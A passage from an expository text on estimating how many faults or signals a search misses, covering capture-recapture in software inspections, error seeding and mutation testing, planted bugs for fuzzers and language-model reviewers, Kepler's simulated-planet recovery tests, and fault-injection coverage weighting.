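where k is the number of inspectors, D the number of different faults they found together, and f₁ the number that exactly one of them found. The formula assumes that the number of missed faults shrinks in proportion to 1/k as the team grows. More elaborate versions also use the numbers of faults that two, three or more inspectors found.

The next table applies the simple version to the program with 50 easy and 50 hard faults, using average counts. It also gives the maximum-likelihood estimate for equally difficult faults.

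| Searchers | Different faults found | Estimate if all faults are equally difficult | Jackknife estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 61 | 68 |
| 4 | 67 | 68 | 78 |
| 6 | 73 | 74 | 88 |

If all faults are assumed to be equally hard to find, the estimate for six searchers suggests that the search is almost complete, although 27 faults remain. The searchers keep finding the same 50 easy faults, which makes the search seem more thorough than it is. The jackknife estimate is better because most of the hard faults on the list were each found by only one searcher. It is still too low, and it can never be more than twice D, or 1.5 times D with two searchers.

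El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated a similar situation. Their documents had 30 faults, and each inspector had a 0.72 probability of finding an easy fault and a 0.08 probability of finding a hard one. The table gives the median error over 1,000 simulated inspections, excluding those that produced no estimate.

| Hard faults out of 30 | Tagging ratio | Jackknife |
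|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3% | +7% |
| 10 | −30% | −23% |
| 20 | −57% | −53% |

The formula N / (1 + V²) predicts errors of −26 and −51 per cent for the tagging ratio in the last two rows, so unequal difficulty accounts for most of the shortfall. When all 30 faults were hard, they were again equally likely to be found, but the inspectors found too few to estimate from. In 808 of the 1,000 inspections, the two inspectors found no fault in common, so the ratio was undefined.

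### Tests on documents with known faults

A researcher can measure the error of an estimate in a real inspection only by knowing how many faults the document contains. The earliest trials of tagging in inspections lacked this number, and Briand and colleagues report that the researchers instead asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. This check is weak because inspectors who have all missed the same faults will find a low estimate plausible.

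Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, used an ordinary text with a known total of 38 planted spelling and grammar errors, so the results may not carry over to software. The standard estimate of the total was too low. They then sorted the errors into two classes according to how many inspectors found them. This resembles Rudner's Model 2, except that the inspection results determine the classes.

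Wohlin and colleagues divided the errors into two classes. When one class held the errors that more than 40 per cent of the inspectors had found, the estimate improved but was still too low. When it held only the errors that a single inspector had found, the estimate was too high. They concluded that the correction improved the estimate, but it relies on a factor drawn from experience, and the result depends on how the classes are divided.

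Briand and colleagues used data from two experiments on real requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Software professionals inspected the documents at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Two of the documents specified software for satellite ground support, one for a cash machine and one for a parking garage. The experimenters planted real mistakes by putting back faults that developers had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development. Because the documents changed slightly between the experiments, Briand and colleagues treated them as eight documents, with 15 to 29 faults and six to eight inspectors each.

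From these data they formed every possible team of each size. A document with six inspectors, for example, gives 20 teams of three. They compared each team's estimate with the known total and treated a median error of more than 20 per cent as too large for practical use.

| Inspectors | All chances equal | Inspectors vary | Faults vary (jackknife) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −36% | −45% | −52% |
| 3 | −28% | −34% | −28% |

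All of these median errors exceed the limit. The jackknife did worst with two inspectors, when it can add little to the number of faults found. With four or more inspectors, the models in which only the faults vary had median errors of 5 to 16 per cent. The number of faults in the document mattered less, and the median error improved little beyond about 12 faults.

For teams of four, allowing the faults to vary in difficulty made the estimates significantly more accurate than assuming equal chances of detection. Allowing only the inspectors to vary in ability did not significantly improve accuracy, and allowing both to vary was not significantly better than varying the faults alone. Briand and colleagues note that the inspectors were experienced professionals in a mature organisation, so differences in ability may matter more in teams that include beginners.

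They recommended the jackknife for teams of four or five. Anne Chao's estimator for the same model had a similar average error, but it occasionally produced extreme overestimates with small teams. It also gave no estimate in about 4 per cent of cases with four or more inspectors, while the jackknife always gave one.

Briand and colleagues tried to correct estimates that were usually too low by multiplying them by a factor based on past inspections, but this did not work for teams of two or three. With two inspectors, the correction roughly doubled the jackknife estimate and multiplied the variance of its error by 3.7. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, while those that had been about right became too high.

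A single factor cannot suit inspections that differ widely in thoroughness. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* lists results from the same NASA experiments. In 1994 one team found 6 of the 18 faults in a satellite specification, and in 1995 another team found all 15 in a revised version. The first team had six inspectors, so with six faults found, the simple jackknife formula could have given an estimate of at most 11 faults.

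Padberg considers tagging estimates too unreliable for practical use and proposes a method that compares an inspection with past ones whose total number of faults is known. When the data were split in half by type of application, the method had an average error of 6.6 per cent on one half. It indicated low confidence in its estimates for the other half, and Padberg discarded them. The method therefore depends on records of similar documents, much as seeding does.

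Researchers still disagree about the best estimator. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife but that there was little experience of using it in real projects. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008), which used data from 73 inspectors, instead favours sample-coverage estimators. These use the number of faults that only one inspector found to judge how complete the search was. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* also reports that sample-coverage estimators need the fewest inspectors for an accurate result.

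Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, examined requirements documents from a student project in which nobody had planted the faults. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, so a tester cannot assume that a tagging estimate is a lower limit.

An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that managers mainly want to know whether to inspect a document again. In the two-class example, two searchers find 59 of 100 faults, but the tagging estimate of 61 faults in total implies that they have found 97 per cent. A manager who requires at least 57 per cent, the average for code inspections in a review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite, would correctly accept the document. A manager who requires 70 per cent would wrongly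 accept it.

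## Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults give a correct estimate only if a search finds them about as often as it finds real ones. In *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, Knight and Ammann tested this with 17 Pascal programs written independently to do the same job. From these they produced 408 versions, each with one planted fault. They measured how hard a fault was to find by its mean time to failure, the average number of runs before the fault makes the program fail. For example, a fault that affects one input in a million causes a failure after about a million runs.

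Knight and Ammann found that they could plant faults of almost any difficulty, but could not make them all equally difficult to find. The real faults in the programs also varied widely in difficulty. They took these results as support for the assumption that planted and real faults are about equally hard to find, but the results show only that the two groups cover similar ranges. If nine in ten planted faults are easy to find and nine in ten real faults are hard, the ranges can still match, yet testers will find far more of the planted faults. Because the ranges are similar, a tester could plant a realistic set of faults, but the experiment does not show how to choose it.

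Choosing which faults to plant by type would not be enough, because faults of the same type also differed in how hard they were to find. A tester who knows that a fifth of a program's real faults are wrong comparisons could make a fifth of the planted faults wrong comparisons too, but the planted ones might still be much easier to find than the real ones.

The experiment also disproved the assumption that faults do not affect one another, since a planted fault occasionally corrected a real one. This could happen if a loop stops one step too early and the planted fault makes it run one step longer. The loop then works, so the tester records the planted fault as missed, although it causes no failures, and cannot find the real fault until somebody removes the planted one. Knight and Ammann thought that error seeding could still be useful if its model took these results into account.

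### The size of a fault

*A Semantic Model of Program Faults* (Offutt and Hayes, 1995) explains why a fault's appearance is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. It defines a fault's *syntactic size* as the fewest statements or symbols one must change to correct the program, and its *semantic size* as the share of possible inputs for which the fault makes the output wrong.

The amount of code needed to fix a fault can be very different from the share of inputs the fault affects. If a loop should add one to every number in a list but subtracts one instead, a single wrong symbol spoils the output for every input. A program that calculates the median of a list instead of the mean needs much more rewriting, but its output is still correct for many lists. Writing "greater than or equal to" in place of "greater than" is small in both senses, because it changes one operator and matters only when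 the compared values are equal.

Semantic size determines how easily random testing finds a fault. If a fault affects a share s of inputs, a single random test finds it with probability s, and n independent tests find it with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The average number of runs before the first failure is 1/s, so Knight and Ammann's measure of difficulty is closely related to semantic size.

Offutt and Hayes suggest calling a set of planted faults realistic if their semantic sizes are distributed like those of real faults. A tester can estimate a fault's semantic size by running many tests and counting how many expose it. In 1995 there was little data on the semantic sizes of real faults, but Offutt and Hayes expected them to be fairly easy to measure.

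### Mutation

Planting faults by hand is slow, and two people will rarely plant the same ones. Researchers therefore often use a mutation testing tool to plant faults automatically. The tool applies fixed rules, called mutation operators, wherever it can. These rules typically change a constant, swap one operator in the code for another, reverse a condition or delete a statement. Each application produces one changed copy of the program, called a *mutant*. A program of about 6,000 lines can yield more than 11,000 mutants.

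The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that a set of tests detects. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. These *equivalent mutants* have a semantic size of zero, and no general procedure can identify all of them. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests detect 80, the score is 80 per cent, although the tests have detected 89 per cent of the detectable mutants.

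A mutation score is a detection rate for planted faults, but it does not estimate how many real faults remain. Cameron describes the usual situation, in which the program already passes all its tests and the tester wants to know whether they are good enough to stop testing. Because those tests have found none of the real faults still in the program, the seeding formula would give an estimate of zero however many remain.

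Offutt and Hayes argue that mutation, unlike error seeding, may not need faults that match real ones in difficulty, and that harder faults may be better because they force testers to write stronger tests. They ran 500 random tests on every mutant of ten small numerical programs. On average, mutants from five operators recommended in earlier work failed on about 32 per cent of the tests, and the other mutants failed on about 40 per cent. These faults are very easy to detect, since ten random tests have about a 98 per cent chance of catching a mutant that fails on 32 per cent of inputs.

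### Mutants and hand-planted faults

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults in Space, a program of 5,905 lines developed at the European Space Agency. Earlier researchers had collected 38 faults found during its testing and use, along with 13,585 test cases. Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of 100 from these test cases and ran them on the real faults and on a tenth of the mutants. On average, a set detected 77 per cent of the real faults and 75 per cent of the mutants.

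This is a very close match for error seeding. If the same tests found 77 of 100 real faults in another program, the mutants' detection rate would give an estimate of 103. However, Andrews and colleagues excluded every mutant that no test in the pool detected, assuming it was equivalent to the original program. They acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong for some mutants. If so, excluding those hard-to-detect faults would make mutants seem easier to detect than they are.

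They also studied seven smaller programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible. The tests detected a smaller share of these faults than of the mutants, with a gap that ranged from 6 to 34 percentage points and averaged 22. An average test detected 3.5 per cent of the hand-planted faults, compared with 14 per cent of the real faults in Space.

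The hand-planted faults were difficult to detect largely because of how they were selected, so they do not necessarily show that people tend to plant faults that are too hard. The researchers who created the set had discarded every fault that 350 or more of their tests detected, about 38 per cent of the original faults, and another 18 per cent as too hard. None of the eight programs had both real and hand-planted faults, so the comparison also depends on Space, the program with real faults, being similar to the much smaller programs with planted ones.

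*Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, a later paper by Andrews, Briand and colleagues, found that mutants also matched the real faults in Space when the tests were chosen to run a given share of the code. The researchers expected the match to vary elsewhere. For example, if programmers review the code carefully before testing it, mostly hard-to-detect faults will remain, and the tester should use only the mutants that are hardest to detect.

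In another experiment on Space, Frankl and Iakounenko wanted to represent a program that had already been tested a fair amount, so they kept only the faults that caused failures in fewer than 1.5 per cent of tests. Only 11 of their 33 faults qualified. A set of 100 random tests would find a fault at the 1.5 per cent limit about 78 per cent of the time, but would find a fault that affects one input in a thousand only about 10 per cent of the time. Mutants that match the full set of faults in a new program will therefore be easier to find than the faults that remain after its first round of testing.

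### Real faults that mutants do not represent

One program with 38 known faults is a small basis for a general conclusion. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues studied real faults from five open-source Java programs with a total of 321,000 lines. They searched the programs' records for corrections and, from 1,179 candidates, kept the 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes.

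One study tested whether mutants, which are copies of a program with small planted faults, represent real faults. For each real fault, it compared two almost identical sets of the developers' own tests, only one of which contained a test that exposed the fault. If mutants represent that fault, adding the test should also expose at least one more mutant. This happened for 73 per cent of the real faults.

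Part of this effect came from tests that ran new code and so detected many more mutants. When the added test ran no new code, it detected two more mutants on average, and in about 40 per cent of cases it detected no additional mutants.

Just and colleagues examined the 95 faults for which the added tests had exposed no further mutants. They judged that better versions of the existing operators could represent 25 of them and new operators another 7. They saw no suitable operator for the other 63, which made up 17 per cent of all the faults in the study. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the programmers had to change or rewrite it. These faults resemble the misunderstandings that Weinberg considered very hard to imitate.

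Even a real fault with a short correction can be difficult to represent with a planted one. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. But the product of two extremely small numbers can round to zero even though neither number is zero. The correct version checks each number separately.

A tester who plants only mutants plants no faults of these kinds. The estimate can still be right if the tests happen to find real faults of these kinds at the same average rate as they find mutants, but the tester cannot tell from the mutants whether this is the case.

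### Faults planted for fuzzers

Planted faults can also be too easy to find because of where they are. Security researchers look for exploitable faults with *fuzzers*, tools that run a program on many random or altered inputs and watch for crashes. They often compare fuzzers on programs with planted faults. LAVA, a popular tool for planting faults, records how a program processes a real input, looks for input bytes that hardly affect the run, and adds code that crashes the program if those bytes take a particular value.

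This method lets LAVA confirm that an input can trigger each planted fault, but it also places the faults beside code that an ordinary input already reaches. A real fault may be in code that very few inputs reach.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, 2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted faults, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the planted faults, but none of at least 50 publicly reported real faults in the same programs.

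This result exaggerates the difference. Most of the real faults become visible only with a memory checker that Bundt and colleagues had switched off, while the planted ones cause crashes without it. In tcpdump, which analyses network traffic, all 17 real faults with known triggering inputs also needed command-line options that the experiment did not use. No amount of fuzzing with the chosen options could have reached these faults, just as a detection pipeline cannot find AI failures that it does not cover.

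Bundt and colleagues therefore looked at how close the fuzzers had come to the faults. In the three programs with known real faults, 172 of the 204 planted faults were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers usually reached within an hour. In SQLite, a database program, the inputs known to trigger real faults ran about 10,500 blocks of code, and the fuzzers never reached 34 per cent of those blocks.

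Two real faults in a program called file provide a fairer comparison, since they could be detected without the memory checker. The fuzzers reached all but 13 of the 1,831 blocks run by the program's known fault-triggering inputs, but found neither fault. Reaching the faults required passing through at least two functions outside the commonly reached code. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the program's four known real faults.

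The history of the programs also contributed to the difference. Other researchers had been fuzzing the file utility continuously for years and had presumably removed most of its easy faults. The planted faults were new, so the easy ones were still there.

Fuzzers can also exploit the way LAVA plants faults. Many of its faults are triggered when four bytes of the input match a constant stored in the program. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted faults (about 2 per cent) by itself and 655 (76 per cent) when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of constants extracted from each program. The list would probably help much less with real faults, which usually depend on the input in more complicated ways.

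### Faults written by language models

A language model can change several lines at once and take the surrounding code into account, so the faults it plants might be more realistic than mutants. Much of the recent work concerns hardware, where engineers describe a chip's circuits in code and test the design before manufacturing it. *BugGen 2.0* (2026) explains that engineers plant faults in these designs because they want to grade their tests, but large collections of known faults are hard to obtain.

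In *BugGen* (2025), language models wrote more than 500 different faults for five open-source chip designs. These exposed significantly more gaps in the tests than faults from an industrial planting tool. Harder planted faults help find such gaps, but planted faults that are too hard to detect distort estimates of the number of real faults as much as ones that are too easy.

*SWE-Synth* (2025) describes a test of whether people can recognise faults written by a language model. Eleven participants with Python experience judged a mixture of these and real faults from GitHub, with a short description of each. They were right in 55 per cent of 377 judgements, slightly better than guessing. They correctly identified 65 per cent of the real faults, but only 45 per cent of the artificial ones.

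However, a planted fault that looks real may still be easier to find than a real one, because it may make the program fail on every input. The participants already knew that each example contained a fault and only had to decide where it came from.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly measured how hard faults are to detect. Twelve language models reviewed 42 hardware designs by reading the code and its specification without running anything. Each design had a correct version, a mutant with one changed operator, and a version with a real fault. The real faults were mistakes that other language models had made when writing the code. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6 per cent) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8 per cent).

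Mahmud suggests that a mutant stands out because one symbol is wrong, while the real faults are part of code that a model generated to look right. Ten of the twelve reviewers missed fewer mutants than real faults. But the total of 504 counts each of the 42 faults once per reviewer, so a few difficult designs could account for many of the misses.

The reviewers caught 98.2 per cent of the mutants and 94.4 per cent of the real faults, a small difference that greatly changes the estimate of how many real faults they missed. Dividing the 476 real faults they caught by their detection rate for mutants would suggest that they had missed about 9, when they had actually missed 28.

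Two other results from the same work show how labelling and false alarms can distort a detection rate. Six of the original 120 designs labelled faulty behaved correctly and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. These six accounted for half of all apparent misses, so Mahmud removed them. Some reviewers caught most faults by rejecting most designs. In the remaining 114 pairs of faulty and correct designs, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8 per cent of the faulty ones but rejected 59 per cent of the correct ones.

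A reviewer may reject a faulty design for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74 per cent of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41 per cent. Across all reviewers, the reviewer identified the actual fault in 94 per cent of correct rejections. A tester estimating the number of real faults should count a planted fault as found only if the reviewer identifies it.

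### Ranking detectors and measuring their detection rates

Planted faults that are too easy to find can still show which of two searches is better. The table applies the formula 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ to planted faults that each affect 2 per cent of inputs and real faults that each affect 0.5 per cent.

| Random tests | Planted faults found | Real faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
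| 200 | 98% | 63% |
| 400 | Nearly 100% | 87% |

Searches that run more tests find more faults of both kinds, so ranking searches by the planted faults they find gives the correct order even though the detection rates are wrong. But searches of 200 tests or more find almost the same number of planted faults, while 400 tests find many more real faults than 200. For a similar reason, Bundt and colleagues advise against using the easiest planted faults to compare fuzzers.

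Just and colleagues provide evidence that mutation scores can be used to rank sets of tests by how well they detect real faults. They used automatic tools to generate about 35,000 sets and, for each of 194 real faults, compared the mutation scores of sets that detected it with those of sets that did not. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only mutants in code that both sets ran. For 182 of the 194 faults, the sets that detected the fault had significantly higher scores.

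The ranking is less reliable for individual pairs. If one set of tests detects a real fault and another does not, the first has the higher mutation score about 66 to 81 per cent of the time on average, depending on the program. Equivalent mutants, which Just and colleagues did not remove, would lower the score of every set of tests. This matters little when comparing two sets on the same mutants, and the researchers did not interpret the scores as absolute detection rates.

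Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla repeated the Space experiment with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults. This is consistent with the close averages of 75 and 77 per cent, because two detection rates can have the same average across many sets of tests even if the sets that find more mutants don't find more real faults.

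A ranking can also fail when one detector is especially good at finding planted faults. The list of constants greatly improved AFL's performance on LAVA's faults, and could have moved it ahead of a fuzzer that was better at finding real ones. Bundt and colleagues still consider planted faults useful for studying fuzzers' strengths and weaknesses. Their experiment could not show whether the ranking would hold for real faults, because none of the fuzzers found any.

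Measuring an absolute detection rate requires a closer match, and one way to get it is to base planted faults on real ones. Christmansson and Chillarege argue in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults* (1996) that planted faults should represent those observed in use, and they generate theirs from field data. A tester can go further and put old faults back into a corrected program, as Just and colleagues did. Such faults are certainly realistic, but they include only faults that someone has already found.

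This selection lowers the estimate. In the earlier program with 50 easy and 50 hard faults, a search found 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. If a tester plants copies of those 50 found faults in a second, similar program, an equally good search will find nine in ten of the easy copies and one in ten of the hard ones, or 82 per cent overall. It will find 50 of the second program's 100 real faults, so the tester will estimate a total of 50 / 0.82, or about 61. Tagging gave the same estimate for the first program, because both methods measure one search using only faults that another search found.

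## Measuring the detection rate as a function of the case

A tester who doesn't know the mix of real faults can avoid having to imitate it. The tester picks a property that affects detection and that anyone can measure on a find, such as the size of a signal, and plants cases at every value of it. The share found at each value is the detection rate for cases of that kind. The estimated number of real cases is then

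N ≈ Σ 1/p(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the real finds, xᵢ is the property measured on find i, and p(x) is the detection rate at x. If the search finds one in ten cases of a certain size, each real find of that size stands for ten real cases.

Suppose that signals come in three sizes and the tester plants 100 of each.

| Size | Planted cases found | Detection rate | Real cases found | Weight of each find | Estimated real cases |
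|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 | 90% | 18 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Medium | 50 | 50% | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Small | 10 | 10% | 6 | 10 | 60 |

The search has found 44 real cases, and the estimated total is 120. Dividing 44 by the planted cases' overall detection rate of 50 per cent would give only 88, because a third of the planted cases are small, compared with half of the real ones. As with Rudner's separate estimates for classes of difficulty, the planted mix does not have to match the real one, but this method uses a measurement instead of the tester's judgement.

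Half of the estimate now comes from the six small cases that were found. The exact 95 per cent interval for a detection rate of 10 in 100 runs from about 5 to 18 per cent, and that uncertainty alone would put the number of small cases anywhere between 34 and 122. Planting more small cases narrows this range, but it does not reduce the chance variation in how many real ones are found.

### Simulated planets in real telescope data

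Astronomers have used this method on a large scale. From 2009 to 2013 NASA used the Kepler space telescope to observe more than 150,000 stars and find out how common planets are, especially rocky planets that orbit Sun-like stars at distances where water could be liquid. During a transit, when a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly. This happens once per orbit. A software pipeline measures each star's brightness, removes disturbances caused by the instrument, searches for repeated dips and rejects those that look like artefacts.

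To learn how many planets the pipeline misses, researchers take the recorded pixels of a real star, add the dimming that an imaginary planet would cause, and run the pipeline as usual. They count the planet as recovered if the pipeline reports a signal with the right period and timing. The planted signal is mixed with the star's flickering and the telescope's noise, so researchers don't need to simulate either.

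The most important property is signal strength, the ratio of the combined dips to the noise. The pipeline requires at least three transits and a signal strength of at least 7.1. If the noise were perfectly random, it would push half of the signals with a true strength of 7.1 below this threshold, and the pipeline would detect the other half. It would detect 84 per cent of signals with a true strength of 8.1.

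The real pipeline did worse than this. In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II*, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2015) planted 10,341 simulated planets in one year of data, and the pipeline recovered 9,123 (88 per cent). At the threshold, however, it recovered only about 26 per cent of signals from stars broadly like the Sun and 12 per cent from other stars.

The planted planets also helped to explain the misses. Of the 1,218 that the pipeline missed, 397 had signals more than twice as strong as the threshold. About three quarters of these had orbits shorter than three days, and were missed because a filter that removes a star's regular flickering had also removed the planets' regular dips.

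The next experiment showed that signal strength alone does not always predict detection. Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline. III*, used 159,013 simulated planets and all four years of data. A programming error in the new version of the pipeline made its check against false alarms reject many good signals, nearly all from planets with orbits longer than 40 days. The recovery rate fell from about 90 per cent for orbits under 150 days to below 70 per cent for orbits over 400 days. Without the planted signals, astronomers could have concluded that planets with long orbits are rarer in the galaxy than they are.

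The error also varied randomly from star to star, so Christiansen and colleagues could not reconstruct how the pipeline would have behaved without it. They strongly recommended using that catalogue to estimate planet numbers only for orbits shorter than 40 days.

*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline. IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) reports that, after programmers had corrected the error, the pipeline recovered 45,281 of 146,295 simulated planets, or 31 per cent. The rate had been 88 per cent in the one-year experiment. It fell because the researchers had deliberately planted many signals below the threshold to see where detection begins, not because the pipeline had become worse. An overall recovery rate depends on which signals the tester plants, so it is a poor measure of how well the search works.

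For strong signals, the recovery rate was 90 to 95 per cent across most conditions. It was 95 to 96 per cent for most orbits up to 300 days and 87 to 91 per cent for the longest orbits. It levelled off at 97 per cent for stars with well-behaved noise and at 90 per cent for stars whose brightness varied more irregularly.

Christiansen (2017), in *Planet Detection Metrics*, fitted a curve to this experiment's results for Sun-like stars. On that curve, the recovery rate is about 19 per cent at the threshold, 50 per cent at a strength of 8.41 and 93 per cent at a strength of 12, and it levels off at about 94 per cent. A planet found at the threshold therefore counts as about five planets, and one found at a strength of 12 as little more than one.

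### From planets found to planets that exist

Most planets never pass in front of their stars as seen from Earth, so no improvement to the pipeline would reveal them. Planted transits cannot measure this loss, but it can be calculated from the geometry of the orbits. Foreman-Mackey, Hogg and Morton (2014), in *Exoplanet population inference and the abundance of Earth analogs*, put the chance of a transit at about 5 per cent for a ten-day orbit, and their formula gives about 0.46 per cent for a one-year orbit. If the pipeline recovers half of the transiting planets, each planet found with a ten-day orbit represents 1/(0.05 × 0.5) = 40 planets, and each one found with a one-year orbit represents about 435.

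The detection rate has to describe all the stars in the survey, including those where the pipeline found nothing. So for each planet found, Christiansen and colleagues calculated how strong its signal would have been around each of about 152,000 stars. They used the measured curve to convert each signal strength into a probability of detection, then averaged the probabilities.

They then repeated the calculation with two curves that earlier researchers had assumed rather than measured. One described a perfect detector, and the other rose in a straight line from no detection at a strength of 6 to certain detection at 16. For orbits of 5 to 160 days, the straight line gave planet numbers that differed by more than three standard errors from those based on the measured curve.

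Foreman-Mackey and colleagues call this weighting the inverse-detection-efficiency method, and astronomers still use it. *Exoplanet Occurrence Rate with Age for FGK Stars in Kepler* (2025) divides the number of planets found per star by the average detection rate for stars of each age. Different ways of averaging changed the estimated number of planets, but not the pattern across ages.

Errors in measuring the finds carry over into their weights. If the tester in the three-size example mistook two of the six small finds for medium ones, those two would each count as two cases instead of ten, and the estimate would fall from 120 to 104. Hsu, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Accuracy of Planet Occurrence Rates from Kepler*, simulated catalogues with a known rate of 0.05 planets per star for one kind of planet near the detection limit. The weighted estimates were consistently too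 low because they used the planets' estimated sizes instead of their true sizes.

Hsu and colleagues instead simulate whole surveys, including the measurement errors and the missed planets, and look for the numbers of planets that produce simulated catalogues similar to the real one. The method was accurate in their tests. With the real data, it gave significantly higher estimates than the weighting method for the number of small planets on orbits longer than 80 days.

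False alarms carry the same weights as real finds, so three false alarms among the six small finds would add 30 to the estimate. A find with probability r of being real should count as r/p. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) corrects for both false alarms and missed planets. Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*, report that such a correction roughly halved the estimated number of small planets on long orbits.

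In the 2020 experiment, the researchers also planted 9,856 simulated pairs of eclipsing stars and 33,978 transits slightly away from the target star. They used these to test whether the final vetting stage, which decides which signals are planets, would reject false positives.

### Planets that Kepler could not detect

Weighting cannot correct for cases the search cannot find. If the three-size example also included 200 tiny signals that the search could never detect, the estimate would still be 120, but the true number would be 320.

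Kepler observed the same stars over a span of 1,420 days. The pipeline required three transits, so it could not detect a planet with an orbit longer than 710 days. A planet that far out could be in the habitable zone of a star somewhat hotter than the Sun. The simulated planets had orbits of up to 500 days, so even the detection rate for orbits between 500 and 710 days is extrapolated.

Results near the limit depend heavily on assumptions. Foreman-Mackey and colleagues studied a catalogue that contained no Earth-sized planet with a one-year orbit around a Sun-like star. Its compilers had assumed that small planets are equally common at all long periods on a logarithmic scale, which implied a density of about 0.12 such planets per star, per logarithmic unit of period and size. Foreman-Mackey's group assumed only that the density changes smoothly, and obtained about 0.02 from the same catalogue.

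Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025) find in *Are We There Yet?* that lowering the minimum size of an "Earth-size" planet from 0.75 to 0.5 times Earth's radius can more than double the estimate, because the pipeline finds few planets that small and each one carries a large weight. Bryson and colleagues report that published estimates of the number of potentially habitable planets per star differ by more than a factor of ten. They consider Kepler's detection limit the main cause, though differences in definitions and data also contribute.

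### Planted faults in dependable computers

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers want to know their *fault-tolerance coverage*, the share of faults that the computer's protections can handle. This is different from a detection pipeline's coverage. Arlat, in *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability*, lists three kinds of protection: error detection, recovery and masking. For example, three processors that vote on each result can mask a wrong answer from one of them. A dependable computer may run for years between failures, so instead of waiting, engineers inject faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, and record whether the system handles them.

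The share depends on which faults the engineers inject. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, therefore combine the results of injection with information about how faults occur in use. In its simplest form, the calculation is

C = Σ fᵢcᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of faults in the field that are of kind i, and cᵢ is the share of injected faults of that kind that the system handles. The next table gives an invented example.

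| Kind of fault | Share of faults in the field | Share handled in tests | Unhandled per 1,000 field faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80% | 99% | 8 |
| Processor | 15% | 90% | 15 |
| Software | 5% | 40% | 30 |

The system handles 94.7 per cent of field faults. An engineer who injected equal numbers of each kind and took the plain average would report 76 per cent. The weights can also change after the test. If software faults rose to 10 per cent of the total and memory faults fell to 75 per cent, the number of unhandled faults per 1,000 would rise from 53 to about 83, even with the same protections.

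The same formula gives the detection rate for real cases in the three-size example. The estimated mix is one sixth large, one third medium and one half small, so the rate is 0.9/6 + 0.5/3 + 0.1/2, or 37 per cent, which matches 44 finds out of 120. The tester could infer the mix from the finds, but an engineer predicting how a new computer will perform has to know it beforehand, usually from records of earlier machines. Those records are incomplete, so the engineer should also weight each recorded fault by one over its chance of detection.

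The outcome of a fault also depends on what the computer is doing. A flipped bit does no harm if the program overwrites it before reading it. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) therefore samples combinations of fault and activity. One way is to divide the combinations into groups and sample each group separately. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) studies how to calculate confidence limits for such samples.

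Sampling by group can make the estimate more precise for the same effort. In the invented example, 300 faults drawn at random in field proportions give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Injecting 100 of each kind and weighting the results by those proportions reduces it to about 0.95.

Engineers also inject faults to find weaknesses, and for this they may choose faults unlike those in the field. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) bases each round of injection on how much of the system earlier rounds exercised. This can be a good way to discover new problems, but engineers would need to reweight the share of these faults that a system survives before using it to predict performance in the field.

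### Three conditions

Weighting finds by their chance of detection works under three conditions:

- The tester knows which properties govern detection and can measure them on each find.
- The tester can plant cases across the whole range of those properties.
- Every real case has some chance of detection.

A property that the tester has overlooked biases the estimate only if it is distributed differently among planted and real cases. Suppose that the search in the three-size example finds 18 per cent of small signals in quiet data and 2 per cent in noisy data. If half of the planted small signals are in noisy data, the measured detection rate is 10 per cent. If 80 per cent of the real small signals are in noisy data, their true detection rate is 5.2 per cent, and the six detections imply about 115 real signals rather than 60. Planting signals at random among real stars prevents this error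 only if real planets are spread among the stars in the same way. Even after the 2020 experiment, Christiansen and colleagues warned that the pipeline's detection rate might depend on properties they had not identified.

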